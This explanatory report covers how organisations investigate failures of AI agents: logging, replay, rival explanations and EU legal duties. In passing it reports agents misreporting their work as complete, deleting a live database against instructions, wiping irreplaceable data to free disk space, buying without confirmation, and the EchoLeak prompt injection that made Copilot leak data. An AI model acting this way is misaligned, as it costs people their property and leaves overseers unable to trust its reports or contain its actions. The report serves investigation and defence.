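# Diagnosing failures of autonomous AI agents in organisations: investigation, challenge, evidence and accountability

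## What counts as an agent failure, and why is it hard to explain?

An AI agent is an AI model given tools and instructions so that it can carry out a task over many steps by itself. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, analyse data and buy goods, often for hours with nobody watching. When that work goes wrong, diagnosing the failure means establishing, with evidence, what in the agent or its surroundings led to the bad result. The practice borrows from software debugging, reliability engineering, and accident investigation in aviation and health care.

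The developer is the company that builds the model. The operator is the organisation that runs an agent in its own work. The user gives the agent tasks or relies on its results, and may be inside the operator (an employee) or outside it (a customer). The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) uses "provider" for whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The Act uses "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and distributors alike, but this report uses it only for deployers.

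### One run, from instruction to result

An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The scaffolding is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its inputs, runs its tools and passes on its outputs. Some engineers use "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and call the software loop a "harness", while others treat the words as synonyms. Here, "scaffolding" covers both.

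In an invented example, an office manager asks her company's purchasing agent to order 40 desk chairs for no more than €6,000, tax included. The scaffolding assembles the model's first input from the system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every run), the manager's request, a description of each tool, and notes from the agent's memory, which is text saved from earlier runs. The model responds with a request to search a supplier's catalogue. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. After about thirty steps, the model produces a closing message, "The chairs are on their way, within budget." The environment, meaning everything the tools can read or change, now contains an order. The run's trajectory is the chronological record of its inputs, stated reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs.

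The invoice comes to €7,260. At least four explanations fit:

- The price tool returned €150 a chair before tax, although its description promises prices with tax. Forty chairs come to exactly €6,000, and 21% tax does the rest.
- The run grew long, and the scaffolding cut the oldest messages to stay within the model's input limit. The line with the €6,000 was among them.
- Memory held a note from an earlier order with a limit of €7,500, and the model went by the note.
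- The model had the right limit and the right prices in its input, and treated the limit as a figure before tax.

Other causes would produce the same invoice, and quite possibly the same cheerful closing message, such as an outdated clause in the system prompt that allows paying preferred suppliers a quarter more, or a price rise on the supplier's website between the search and the order. The remedies have little in common, though. Correcting the tool's prices achieves nothing if the problem was a stale note in memory. Telling the causes apart requires records of what the model received at each step, and then a test that changes one possible cause at a time.

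Real systems have had faults in most of these places. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that in May 2025 a change to its system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. The paper also describes a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because its scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages, and a support agent that gives generic advice whenever a usage limit blocks its access to the customer's order history. To an outside observer, any of these failures can look like the result of a weak model.

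Sometimes an agent system fails even though no single part seems to be broken. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong, even though each component does roughly what it was built to do. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one live agent system over eight weeks, found the longest-lasting failures in the connections between simple, correct parts.

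A causal factor is a condition without which the failure would not have happened or would have been less likely. A failure usually has several. If the price tool left out the tax and nothing in the scaffolding compared the final total with the limit, both are causal factors, because fixing either one would have stopped the order. Ezell and colleagues describe a chain of causes in which earlier choices about design and context lead to the agent's visible error, which is the cause closest to the harm.

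A mechanism is a stated chain from causal factor to failure, specific enough to predict what happens when one link changes. "The tool returned €150, the model multiplied by 40, and the total passed the check against €6,000" is a mechanism because it predicts that the model, if given prices with tax, would pick cheaper chairs or come back to the manager. "The agent got confused about the budget" is too vague to yield any prediction.

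A post-mortem sets all this out. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large computer systems, defines it as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions taken, the root causes and the follow-up. Google's engineers decide beforehand which events require one, such as any loss of data, and write it without blaming individuals because, they reason, people who fear punishment hide problems. A post-mortem on an agent also needs to explain how its writers know the cause, since so many wrong explanations fit what happened.

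### Failed tasks, poor results and incidents

"The agent failed" can describe three situations, and they call for different investigations.

A single failed task is one attempt whose result does not meet a criterion for success that someone has set. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes what the agent says at the end of a run from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The criterion can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but failed the test as written. Anthropic adds that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task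 specification than an incapable agent.

Sustained underperformance is a shortfall against a stated target over weeks or months. Each run may look unremarkable on its own, so investigators need a baseline to show that there is anything to explain. A usable baseline specifies the success rate the operator expected, on which tasks, and compared with what alternative.

Suppose the purchasing agent gets 9 orders wrong out of 50. If the operator expected 90% of orders to be right, 5 errors would be typical, and chance alone would produce 9 or more about 6% of the time. That is suspicious, but weak evidence that anything needs rebuilding. If the operator expected 98%, chance would almost never produce so many errors. If the operator knows only that nine people complained, it can't calculate an error rate. Pan and colleagues point out that, in AI failure records generally, a count of failures means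 little unless we also know how many tasks, hours or tool calls it covers.

The mix of tasks matters just as much. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine leading models on 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of the projects that involved speeding up existing code, but only 1.3% of those that involved updating a system through successive versions of a standard. If an operator's work shifted from an even split of these two kinds to one quarter the first and three quarters the second, the success rate would fall from about 24% to 12% without any new fault.

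Whether an agent that gets 82% of orders right is failing depends partly on what it replaced. That rate is a disappointment if the previous employee managed 97%, but an improvement if an earlier agent managed 70%. Teams often have no such comparison. Anthropic describes how users then report that the agent feels worse after a change, and the team cannot tell a real decline from noise.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. For example, one agent might handle nine kinds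 of order perfectly and always fail on the tenth, while another succeeds 90% of the time on every kind. With equal numbers of each kind, both average 90%, but their consistency scores are 1 and 0.64. An investigator would know to examine how the first agent handles the tenth kind of order, but no kind would stand out in the second agent's failures.

An incident is an event in which the agent's work causes harm. Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's definition, which covers direct and indirect harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is stricter in several of these areas. For example, harm to health or property must be serious. Rabanser and colleagues cite two well-known cases, in which a Replit coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it and an OpenAI browsing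 agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

An incident can happen during a task that succeeds. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The build passed and the benchmark scored the run as solved, so an operator who investigates only failed tasks would miss the incident.

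### Why the cause is hard to find

When an ordinary program fails, a programmer can often reproduce the failure by running it again with the same input, then follow an error message to somewhere near the fault. Agent failures are usually harder to diagnose because, like some bugs in ordinary software, they occur intermittently or produce no error message.

An agent can act differently each time it is given the same input. A model produces text by sampling from probabilities, so two runs may diverge from an early step. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero reduces this randomness but does not remove it. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) says that variation can also come from how the hosting company rounds the model's numbers, groups requests and distributes the load across machines. When the same database test was run three times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same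 outcome each time on 93% of tasks, and two other models did so on 78–79%. The sequence of actions varies more than the outcome. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which question-answering agents produced between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions in every ten runs. Outcomes also vary on long projects. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts but solved 27.5% of the projects at least once in four tries.

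An agent can fail at a task on one run and succeed on the next, so the most natural repair method, changing something and trying again, is unreliable. If an agent succeeds on a task three times in four, a useless change made after a failure will appear to work three times in four. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a developer looking at one failure may be unable to tell whether it reflects a real defect, chance in sampling, a condition in the environment or some combination.

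Failures can also be silent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses the term for a run that ends without finishing the task while every technical signal, including error reports and response time, stays normal. Rahman and colleagues measured something similar by having people label each step of a run as correct or incorrect. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct by itself. In the live system studied in *When Errors Become Narratives*, thousands of automated tests prevented none of the new kinds of incident, and the best detector was a person reading the output.

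An early error may surface many steps later. Huo and colleagues give the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, after other decisions have been based on it. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Zeng and colleagues, whose steps are whole assignments of several hours, found that agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. These figures may overstate how much errors cause later errors, because some tasks are harder from start to finish. To separate the two effects, Zeng and colleagues propose starting each step from a correct solution to the previous ones, but they have not yet done this.

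Some failed runs also have no early error to find. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, no single mistake decided the result and the failure built up gradually. An investigator who insists on naming one decisive step in such a run will blame a step that did not decide the result.

Finally, an agent's closing message is fluent, but it is more text from the same model and can be wrong in the same ways as the work. A crashed program's error report, by contrast, follows mechanically from the program's state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that confirmed a $686 refund when the database had no record of it. On AppWorld, a test built around everyday apps, such false reports of success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. Zeng and colleagues found that in 52% of failed steps the agent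 reported the work as complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Steps with such a clean report had still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps, so the report carried little information. It was more informative for some models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, whose failure rate was 26% after a clean report and 43% overall.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users describe, classed 10.3% of its cases as agents misrepresenting what they had done. One user learned that an agent had left one of 15 files without a working update while reporting otherwise. The 10.3% figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misrepresent their work across all runs. An agent that completes its task may still misdescribe what it observed, what its files contain or why its solution works, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding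 Agents* (2026).

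## What records must exist before something goes wrong?

There could be evidence for each explanation of the €7,260 chair invoice, but only if somebody arranged to keep it. The supplier's price at the time of the search, the messages that the scaffolding cut and the memory note as it stood that day may all be gone a week later. An operator therefore has to decide what to record before it knows what will fail.

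Ezell and colleagues identify the possible causes of an incident, then the records that would help to test them. They borrow from aviation, where investigators classify the causes of an accident at several levels, from a pilot's unsafe act back to poor supervision and the airline's practices. They divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

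System factors are problems in how people built the agent, and they stay the same from one use to the next. They can be in the training data and human feedback, the learning methods that adjust the model, the system prompt or the scaffolding. A single system factor can cause a whole class of incidents. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had complete access to its own records but still offered only a hypothesis about the cause. It suggested that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, had combined to make the model too flattering.

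Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular deployment or task. The task may be vague, conflict with the system prompt, or come with too little time or money. A tool may be unavailable, outdated or insecure, or may give the agent more power than the task requires. Information may be paywalled or false, or may contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to divert the agent from its user's request.

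Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does with its inputs. Ezell and colleagues sort them by function into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and illustrate them with a coding agent that has to add payments through the company Stripe to a web application:

- In an observation error, the agent overlooks an existing part of the code and plans a duplicate.
- In an understanding error, it misses that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly.
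- In a decision-making error, it builds its own form for card details although Stripe's ready-made one is safer.
- In an execution error, it picks a sound plan but leaves out the code that handles failed payments.

The labels describe visible flaws in the agent's output and make no claim that the agent thinks as a person does.

Cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigation should not stop at "the model misread the limit". Those factors also suggest who could act. After a prompt injection, the people who maintain the scaffolding could filter incoming text better, and the operator could block websites known to carry malicious instructions. Some causes fit two categories, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the one that makes a remedy easier to find. They offer the framework as a source of hypotheses, apply it to one case, and do not test whether investigators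 who use it find the right cause more often.

### Which record bears on which cause

The framework calls for three classes of record. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component. System documentation and access cover how the agent was built, what has changed since, and the means to run it again. Tool information describes each tool and its condition at the time. Ezell and colleagues tabulate which records can help identify which factors. The table below condenses theirs and adds what each record could settle about the chairs.

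| Record | Factors it bears on | What it could settle about the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Whether a clause allowed paying preferred suppliers a quarter more |
| User's request and external information | Contextual | Whether the manager wrote "tax included", and what price the tool returned |
| Logs of scaffolding components | System | Whether the scaffolding cut the line with the limit |
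| Model's stated reasoning, responses and actions, with times and identifiers | All three | Which limit the model worked with, and when it placed the order |
| System documents, change logs, and artifacts such as code | System | Whether somebody had recently changed how the scaffolding shortens long inputs |
| Settings, and access to the model and system | All three, mainly by allowing a rerun | Whether the same input leads to the same order again |
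| Tool version, instructions, access requirements, stored data, state and errors | Contextual | Whether the tool's description promised prices with tax, and whether the price rose before the order |

Records often rule out a cause more easily than they confirm one. If the model's last input before the order contains the €6,000 line, the scaffolding had not cut it. If the line is missing, truncation is a plausible cause, but only a test can show whether the model would have placed the same order with the line included.

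The table understates the value of the user's request and external information by linking them only to contextual factors. Without a record of the full input, an investigator cannot tell whether the model overlooked the limit or never received it. An operator that keeps only the agent's outputs will therefore tend to blame the model for faults in the scaffolding and the tools.

The model's stated reasoning is relevant to all three categories and may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to break a rule. Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always reflect the computation that produced the action, so it is safer to treat it as a source of hypotheses than as proof.

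Logs also need to cover each component separately, because a filter or formatting code can alter a message between the model and a tool. If a second model checks the first model's answers, the logs should also record its inputs and outputs.

Some evidence is not in the operator's logs. If a web-browsing agent's log consists of page snapshots, it won't show that the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Users may be the only people who know which permissions they gave or which software libraries they had installed. A tool's public documentation can change after the incident, so Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident.

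They propose that incident reports include only part of this: the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, a basic description of the tools, and redacted extracts from the logs. Developers and operators should keep the complete logs and the more sensitive system documents, and share them with investigators on request.

### What the public record of EchoLeak left open

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that could read its user's email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in 2025. Ezell and colleagues use the case to see how much investigators can diagnose from public information.

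It is detailed enough to identify candidates in all three categories. Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious email nor stopped confidential data from leaving. The attacker's text was in an inbox that Copilot was allowed to read. The model then followed instructions that did not come from its user.

Outsiders cannot tell why the model followed the hidden commands. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These possibilities call for different repairs. Marking more clearly which text comes from an email could help in the first case, but would do little if the model had already identified the source correctly. The public advisories also do not describe how Microsoft designed the filters or what kinds of email would get through them.

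To settle these questions, Ezell and colleagues would need the email as Copilot received it, the prompts the scaffolding built from it, the model's reasoning and outputs, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. These records would also show whether the fix removed the weakness or blocked only one way of exploiting it.

### What an investigator needs to rerun a failure

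A log can show that the limit was missing from the model's input. To find out whether that caused the order, an investigator can use counterfactual replay, restarting the agent from a saved point with one thing changed, here the restored limit. Replay requires several records that are not needed just to read the log.

The first thing to record is the exact model used, because its everyday name may not be enough to identify it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a public format for recording agent runs, has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered. In its examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the model that answered is "gpt-4-0613". An operator that stores only the requested name may later test a different model without noticing.

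The investigator also needs the complete input to every model call, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions. A version number for the prompt is enough only if the operator keeps the old versions.

The records should also include the model's settings, chiefly the temperature, the maximum answer length and the random seed, which is a number that fixes where the model's random choices start. Reusing the same seed makes the same result more likely but does not guarantee it, so an investigator should plan for many replays.

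Tool state is harder to capture. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Recorded tool results are enough only while the replayed agent makes the same requests as the original. If the restored limit leads the agent to search for cheaper chairs, the log has no results for that search, and today's catalogue may have different prices. The investigator therefore needs a copy of the catalogue from the day of the original run. Using a copy also prevents the replay from placing a real order for another 40 chairs.

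A change log helps investigators identify changes that might have caused a failure. Ezell and colleagues want one for each new version, covering the data and methods used to update the model and any changes to the scaffolding. If the purchasing agent's errors began on a Tuesday and somebody had changed the price tool on the Monday, an investigator would know to reverse that change first in a replay.

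The record should also include each approval, with the approver's name, the time and exactly what the screen displayed. If the manager approved an order labelled "€6,000" with no mention of tax, the approval step is a causal factor, since an accurate label might have stopped the purchase. Investigators could not learn this from an entry that read only "approved".

For severe incidents, even these records may not be enough. Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators secure access to the scaffolding code or the model's internals, using the same version and environment as in the incident. Most operators rent their models and could not grant this access themselves.

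### Which records are usually missing

There appear to be no published figures on how often operators lack each kind of record. Indirect evidence suggests that gaps are common and that the missing content is what investigators most need.

Public incident databases rely largely on news stories and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues note that they contain no activity logs, system details or tool information. One database attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias", a skew in what the model had learned. Fuller records could have shown, for example, whether the skew came from the developer's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

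*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists proof of log retention and records of human oversight among the common weaknesses of smaller operators. According to the IAPP, teams point to an organisational chart when they should be able to name the reviewer, the reviewer's authority and the event that triggers a review. This is a practitioner's judgement, given without measured rates. The records of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI also had gaps, which shows that even a leading developer can fall short.

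Default settings offer firmer evidence, because many teams never change them. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. It records each operation, such as a model call or a tool call, as a span, and the spans of one run form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* say that recording software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs unless somebody turns this on. Recording the arguments sent to a tool and the results it returns is also optional.

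With those defaults, a trace of the chair order could include the agent's version, the model, the names of the tools, the size of each input and any error codes. It would not contain the €6,000 limit, the €150 price, the memory note or the closing message, so investigators could not rule out any of the four explanations. A sudden drop in input size between two calls would suggest that the scaffolding had cut something, but the trace would not show what.

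OpenTelemetry gives sound reasons for this default. The content is often large and sensitive, and an operator may want to give different people access to it than to ordinary performance data. For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace. The document lists a common way to write these references as future work.

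Switching on content capture does not close every gap:

- Application code often runs tools directly. Automatic recording can miss those calls, so developers have to add the recording by hand.
- The recording software may filter or shorten messages, and the step that uploads content to separate storage may alter it first. The stored text can then differ from what the model received.
- For a retrieved document, the recommended minimum is an identifier and a relevance score. If somebody later edits the document, the identifier won't reveal what the agent read.
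- The conventions for agent runs list no field for a tool's state before and after a call, or for a person's approval.

The format is also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says that the conventions for generative AI now have their own repository, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, a guide by the software vendor TrueFoundry, says that they are still being developed there. An operator that adopts the conventions should store their version number with each trace, or a field may be hard to interpret a year later.

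The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have taken a broader approach in ISO/IEC 24970, which covers event logging in all kinds of AI systems. According to iTeh Standards' overview, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use with a risk management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the text had reached its final draft. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was then out for comment. Companies that follow it are meant to be presumed to comply with the AI Act's logging rules.

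The European draft standard requires using risk management to identify which events to log, according to VDE, a German engineering association. This lets a medical device and a purchasing agent follow the same standard, but a log may omit a failure that nobody foresaw. Ezell and colleagues advise recording complete inputs and outputs by default, which depends less on predicting what will go wrong.

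### Why the agent should not write its own log

A log is useful as evidence only if an investigator can trust that nobody has changed it. An agent that can change the log is a threat to that trust even if it has no intent to deceive. The agent that freed disk space by deleting weeks of experimental results could as easily have deleted its own log. An attacker who takes control of an agent through prompt injection can also alter or delete any records the agent can. If the agent writes the log entries itself, they are no more reliable than its closing message.

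The scaffolding should record each message and tool call as it happens, and send the record to storage where the agent has no permission to edit or delete it. Coding agents need particular care because they may be able to change the scaffolding itself. Records kept by other parties provide a further check. For example, if the agent's log lists one order and the supplier's system lists two, something is missing from the log.

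Operators can also store logs in a way that reveals tampering. In a hash chain, software computes a short fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next entry. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the operator should regularly deposit the latest one with an outside party. An auditor can then recompute the chain and check it against the deposited fingerprint.

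The operator has reasons to want a flattering record. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a contributor's post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, argues that a record is evidence only when a stranger can verify it, and is otherwise just documentation. The post reads this requirement into the AI Act, although the Act's article on logging does not mention it. It is still a good standard for an investigation that outsiders will challenge. However, a fingerprint proves only that an entry has not changed since it was stored, so if the scaffolding recorded the wrong price, the chain will preserve that error.

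### The legal duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties only on high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The duties would therefore probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to one that buys office chairs.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must help the provider and the deployer (the operator) monitor the system. The article specifies what an entry must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the identity of the people who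 verified the result.

*Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can override the minimum in both cases. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

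Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a hosting company holds the only copy of an agent's log, the operator may have neither a duty to preserve it nor the means to do so. None of the three articles mentions prompts, stated reasoning or tool state, so an operator could comply with all three and still be unable to choose between explanations for a failure.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance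 harder than expected. Until the duties apply, operators that want to be able to explain failures will need to keep logs voluntarily.

### Privacy, storage and zero-retention contracts

The complete log an investigator wants can also be a detailed file on customers and employees. Messages may contain names, health details or passwords, and tool results may expose whole customer records. Data protection law gives operators reason to delete such material, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on the German data protection site datenschutz notizen, treats this minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules, but the minimum does not justify keeping everything indefinitely.

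Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period and extending it when an investigation begins. The period could be longer from the start for agents that make purchases, help with financial decisions or handle dangerous information. User and session identifiers can be anonymous, and reports can use redacted extracts. Redactions should be visibly marked so that investigators can tell whether the operator removed text afterwards or the model never received it.

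The standard retention period also has to be long enough for the failures the operator hopes to explain. An operator will notice a deleted database within hours, but a slow decline in results may take a quarter to become visible. By then, a 30-day log no longer covers the period when the agent still worked well.

A log that stores every model input in full grows quickly, because each call usually repeats the conversation so far. Suppose the chair order took 30 steps and each added the same amount of text. The model would receive one unit of text at the first step and 30 at the last, or 465 in total. Storing each piece of text once would take 30 units, about a fifteenth as much. This loses no information if the log also lists which pieces each input contained and in what order. Without that list, an investigator could not see that the scaffolding had dropped the line with the limit.

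The developer may not have a copy of an agent's inputs and outputs, though many operators assume it does. As of May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it. Companies with confidential data have good reason to want these agreements, but Ezell and colleagues warn that they may make a full investigation impossible. They suggest restricting which customers are eligible, which could at least reduce misuse.

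When the developer retains no data, how much of the record an operator loses depends on who runs the scaffolding. If the operator runs it, the operator can still log everything it sends and receives, and loses only what the developer alone could see, such as reasoning text that the developer does not pass on. If the operator buys a finished agent as a service, the supplier may hold the prompts, tool calls and scaffolding logs. The operator then needs a contract that lets it export those records, and needs to do so before the supplier's retention period ends.

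## How should an investigation begin?

Before looking for the cause of the failure in the chair order, it is safer for investigators to preserve the records, then confirm that the failure is real and how often it happens, build a timeline, list what changed, collect successful runs, write down several rival explanations, and state what each one predicts. Investigators who start by explaining the failure from the first odd-looking step in the log tend to find support for whatever they noticed first.

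### Preserving the records and confirming the failure

An investigation should begin by preserving evidence, because ordinary work can destroy it. The purchasing agent's next run may overwrite its memory note, an engineer may restart the scaffolding with new settings, and the log may reach the end of its retention period. Before any repairs, the operator should copy the log, the prompts, the memory and the state of the tools, and suspend automatic deletion. Nobody should continue the original session with the agent, since each new message changes the state a replay would start from.

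An agent that is still causing harm has to be stopped first. *Effective Troubleshooting* (2016), from the same Google handbook as *Postmortem Culture*, tells engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as they can before looking for the cause, and to save evidence such as logs while they do so. Withdrawing the purchasing agent's permission to place orders is better than resetting the agent, because it stops the spending and leaves everything else as it was.

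Next, somebody has to check that the agent actually failed. The supplier may have billed the wrong amount, or the manager may have written "before tax" and forgotten. Whoever checks should compare the order in the supplier's system with the original instruction, and not rely on the complaint or the agent's closing message.

How often the failure occurs determines what later tests can show. The operator can search past orders to find out whether overspending happens once in 200 orders or once in five, and can rerun the saved input 20 times, on a copy of the tools, to see how reliably that input fails. If all 20 reruns overspend, a few more after a repair will show whether it worked. If three do, one good run afterwards is very weak evidence, since about 85% of runs would be good without the repair. If none do, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence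 range), or the reruns may lack the condition that caused the failure.

### Timeline, changes and successful runs

Each entry in the timeline needs a time, an event and the record that shows it. "The price tool returned €150" belongs there, but "the agent misread the price" is an interpretation and should come later. A cause has to come before its effect, so a timeline can rule out some explanations with little work. If the scaffolding removed the line with the €6,000 limit only after the agent had placed the order, the removal did not cause the overspending.

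The timeline should begin well before the run, with events such as when the memory note was saved, and continue through every attempt at repair. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) predicts incidents in which agents try to fix a fault, make it worse, and only then bring in people. Those people would face both the original fault and the effects of each failed repair. Unless the timeline includes the agent's repairs, investigators may blame the original fault for damage that a repair caused.

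Listing what changed is useful because, as Google's engineers write in *Effective Troubleshooting*, a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, built this idea into an AI system that investigates cloud outages. They instruct it not to treat a component as the origin of a failure if nothing changed within it. For each proposed cause, the system must identify what changed, when, and how the change explains the symptoms. In their example, a database runs out of memory during a flash sale. The error is conspicuous and a restart would clear it, but the change was a surge of customers several services away, and nothing in the database itself had changed.

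For an agent, the list of recent changes should cover the model version, the system prompt, tool code and descriptions, the scaffolding, memory, permissions, the mix of tasks and any outside websites. A change made shortly before a failure did not necessarily cause it, since an operator that changes something every day will find a recent change before any failure. Other faults have been there from the start. The price tool, for example, may always have left out tax but done no harm until an order came close to its limit.

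Comparing a failed run with successful ones shows whether a suspicious feature is unusual. The successful runs should resemble the failed run as closely as possible, with the same kind of purchase, the same model and prompt, and a similar length. For example, if the scaffolding shortened the input in 60% of the orders that overspent and 60% of those that stayed within budget, shortening was no more common in the failed runs.

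### Rival explanations and what they predict

Investigators who write down several explanations early are less likely to mistake the first plausible one for the answer. The explanations should cover different parts of the system, including the people around it. Requiring a fixed number of them is a bad idea, however. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) required AI models to give three explanations for every software fault, and noticed the models giving a second or third that the evidence barely supported.

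Each explanation then needs predictions, written down before anybody looks at the records they concern. Once investigators have seen a record, they can stretch almost any explanation to fit it. For the four explanations of the chair invoice, the predictions might be these:

| Explanation | What the records should show | What a replay should show |
|---|---|---|
| The price tool left out tax | A result of €150 where the supplier charged €181.50, and the same 21% gap on other orders | Given €181.50, the agent picks cheaper chairs or asks the manager |
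| The scaffolding cut the limit | No €6,000 line in the input just before the order, and more overspending on long runs | With the line restored, the agent stays within €6,000 |
| The model followed an old note | The €7,500 note in that input, and no such overspending before the agent saved it | Without the note, the agent stays within €6,000 |
| The model read the limit as a figure before tax | Both the €6,000 line and the price with tax in that input | A reminder beside the prices that the limit includes tax keeps the agent within it |

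The most useful record to open next is one whose contents would differ depending on which explanation is correct. In this case, that is the model's last input before the order. Reading it takes a few minutes and shows whether it contained the limit, whether it contained the note, and which price the model had.

The invoice shows that the chairs cost exactly €6,000 before tax, which would be an odd coincidence if the agent had no limit or a limit of €7,500. This favours the explanations that involve tax. But whoever wrote those explanations had seen the invoice, so a correct prediction about a record that nobody has opened would be more convincing.

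### How much effort a failure deserves

An operator should decide how far to take each step based on the severity of the failure. But it should always preserve the records, because copying a log takes little effort and nobody knows at the outset how serious a failure is.

Severity depends on the harm done, whether anyone can reverse it, how many runs the fault affects, and what it could do elsewhere. The chair order cost €1,260 too much, and the supplier may take the chairs back. One person could investigate it in an afternoon by reading the last input, checking the price tool and searching for similar orders. The case becomes more serious if the search finds 40 such orders, or if an agent that buys machinery uses the same price tool. A deleted customer database justifies an immediate halt, a team that includes someone who did not build the agent, and many replays.

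A single failed task that hurt nobody seldom deserves its own investigation. The operator can instead count such failures and examine a random sample, which also shows whether they are becoming more common. A near miss deserves as much effort as the harm would have, because the fault is the same and only luck prevented the harm.

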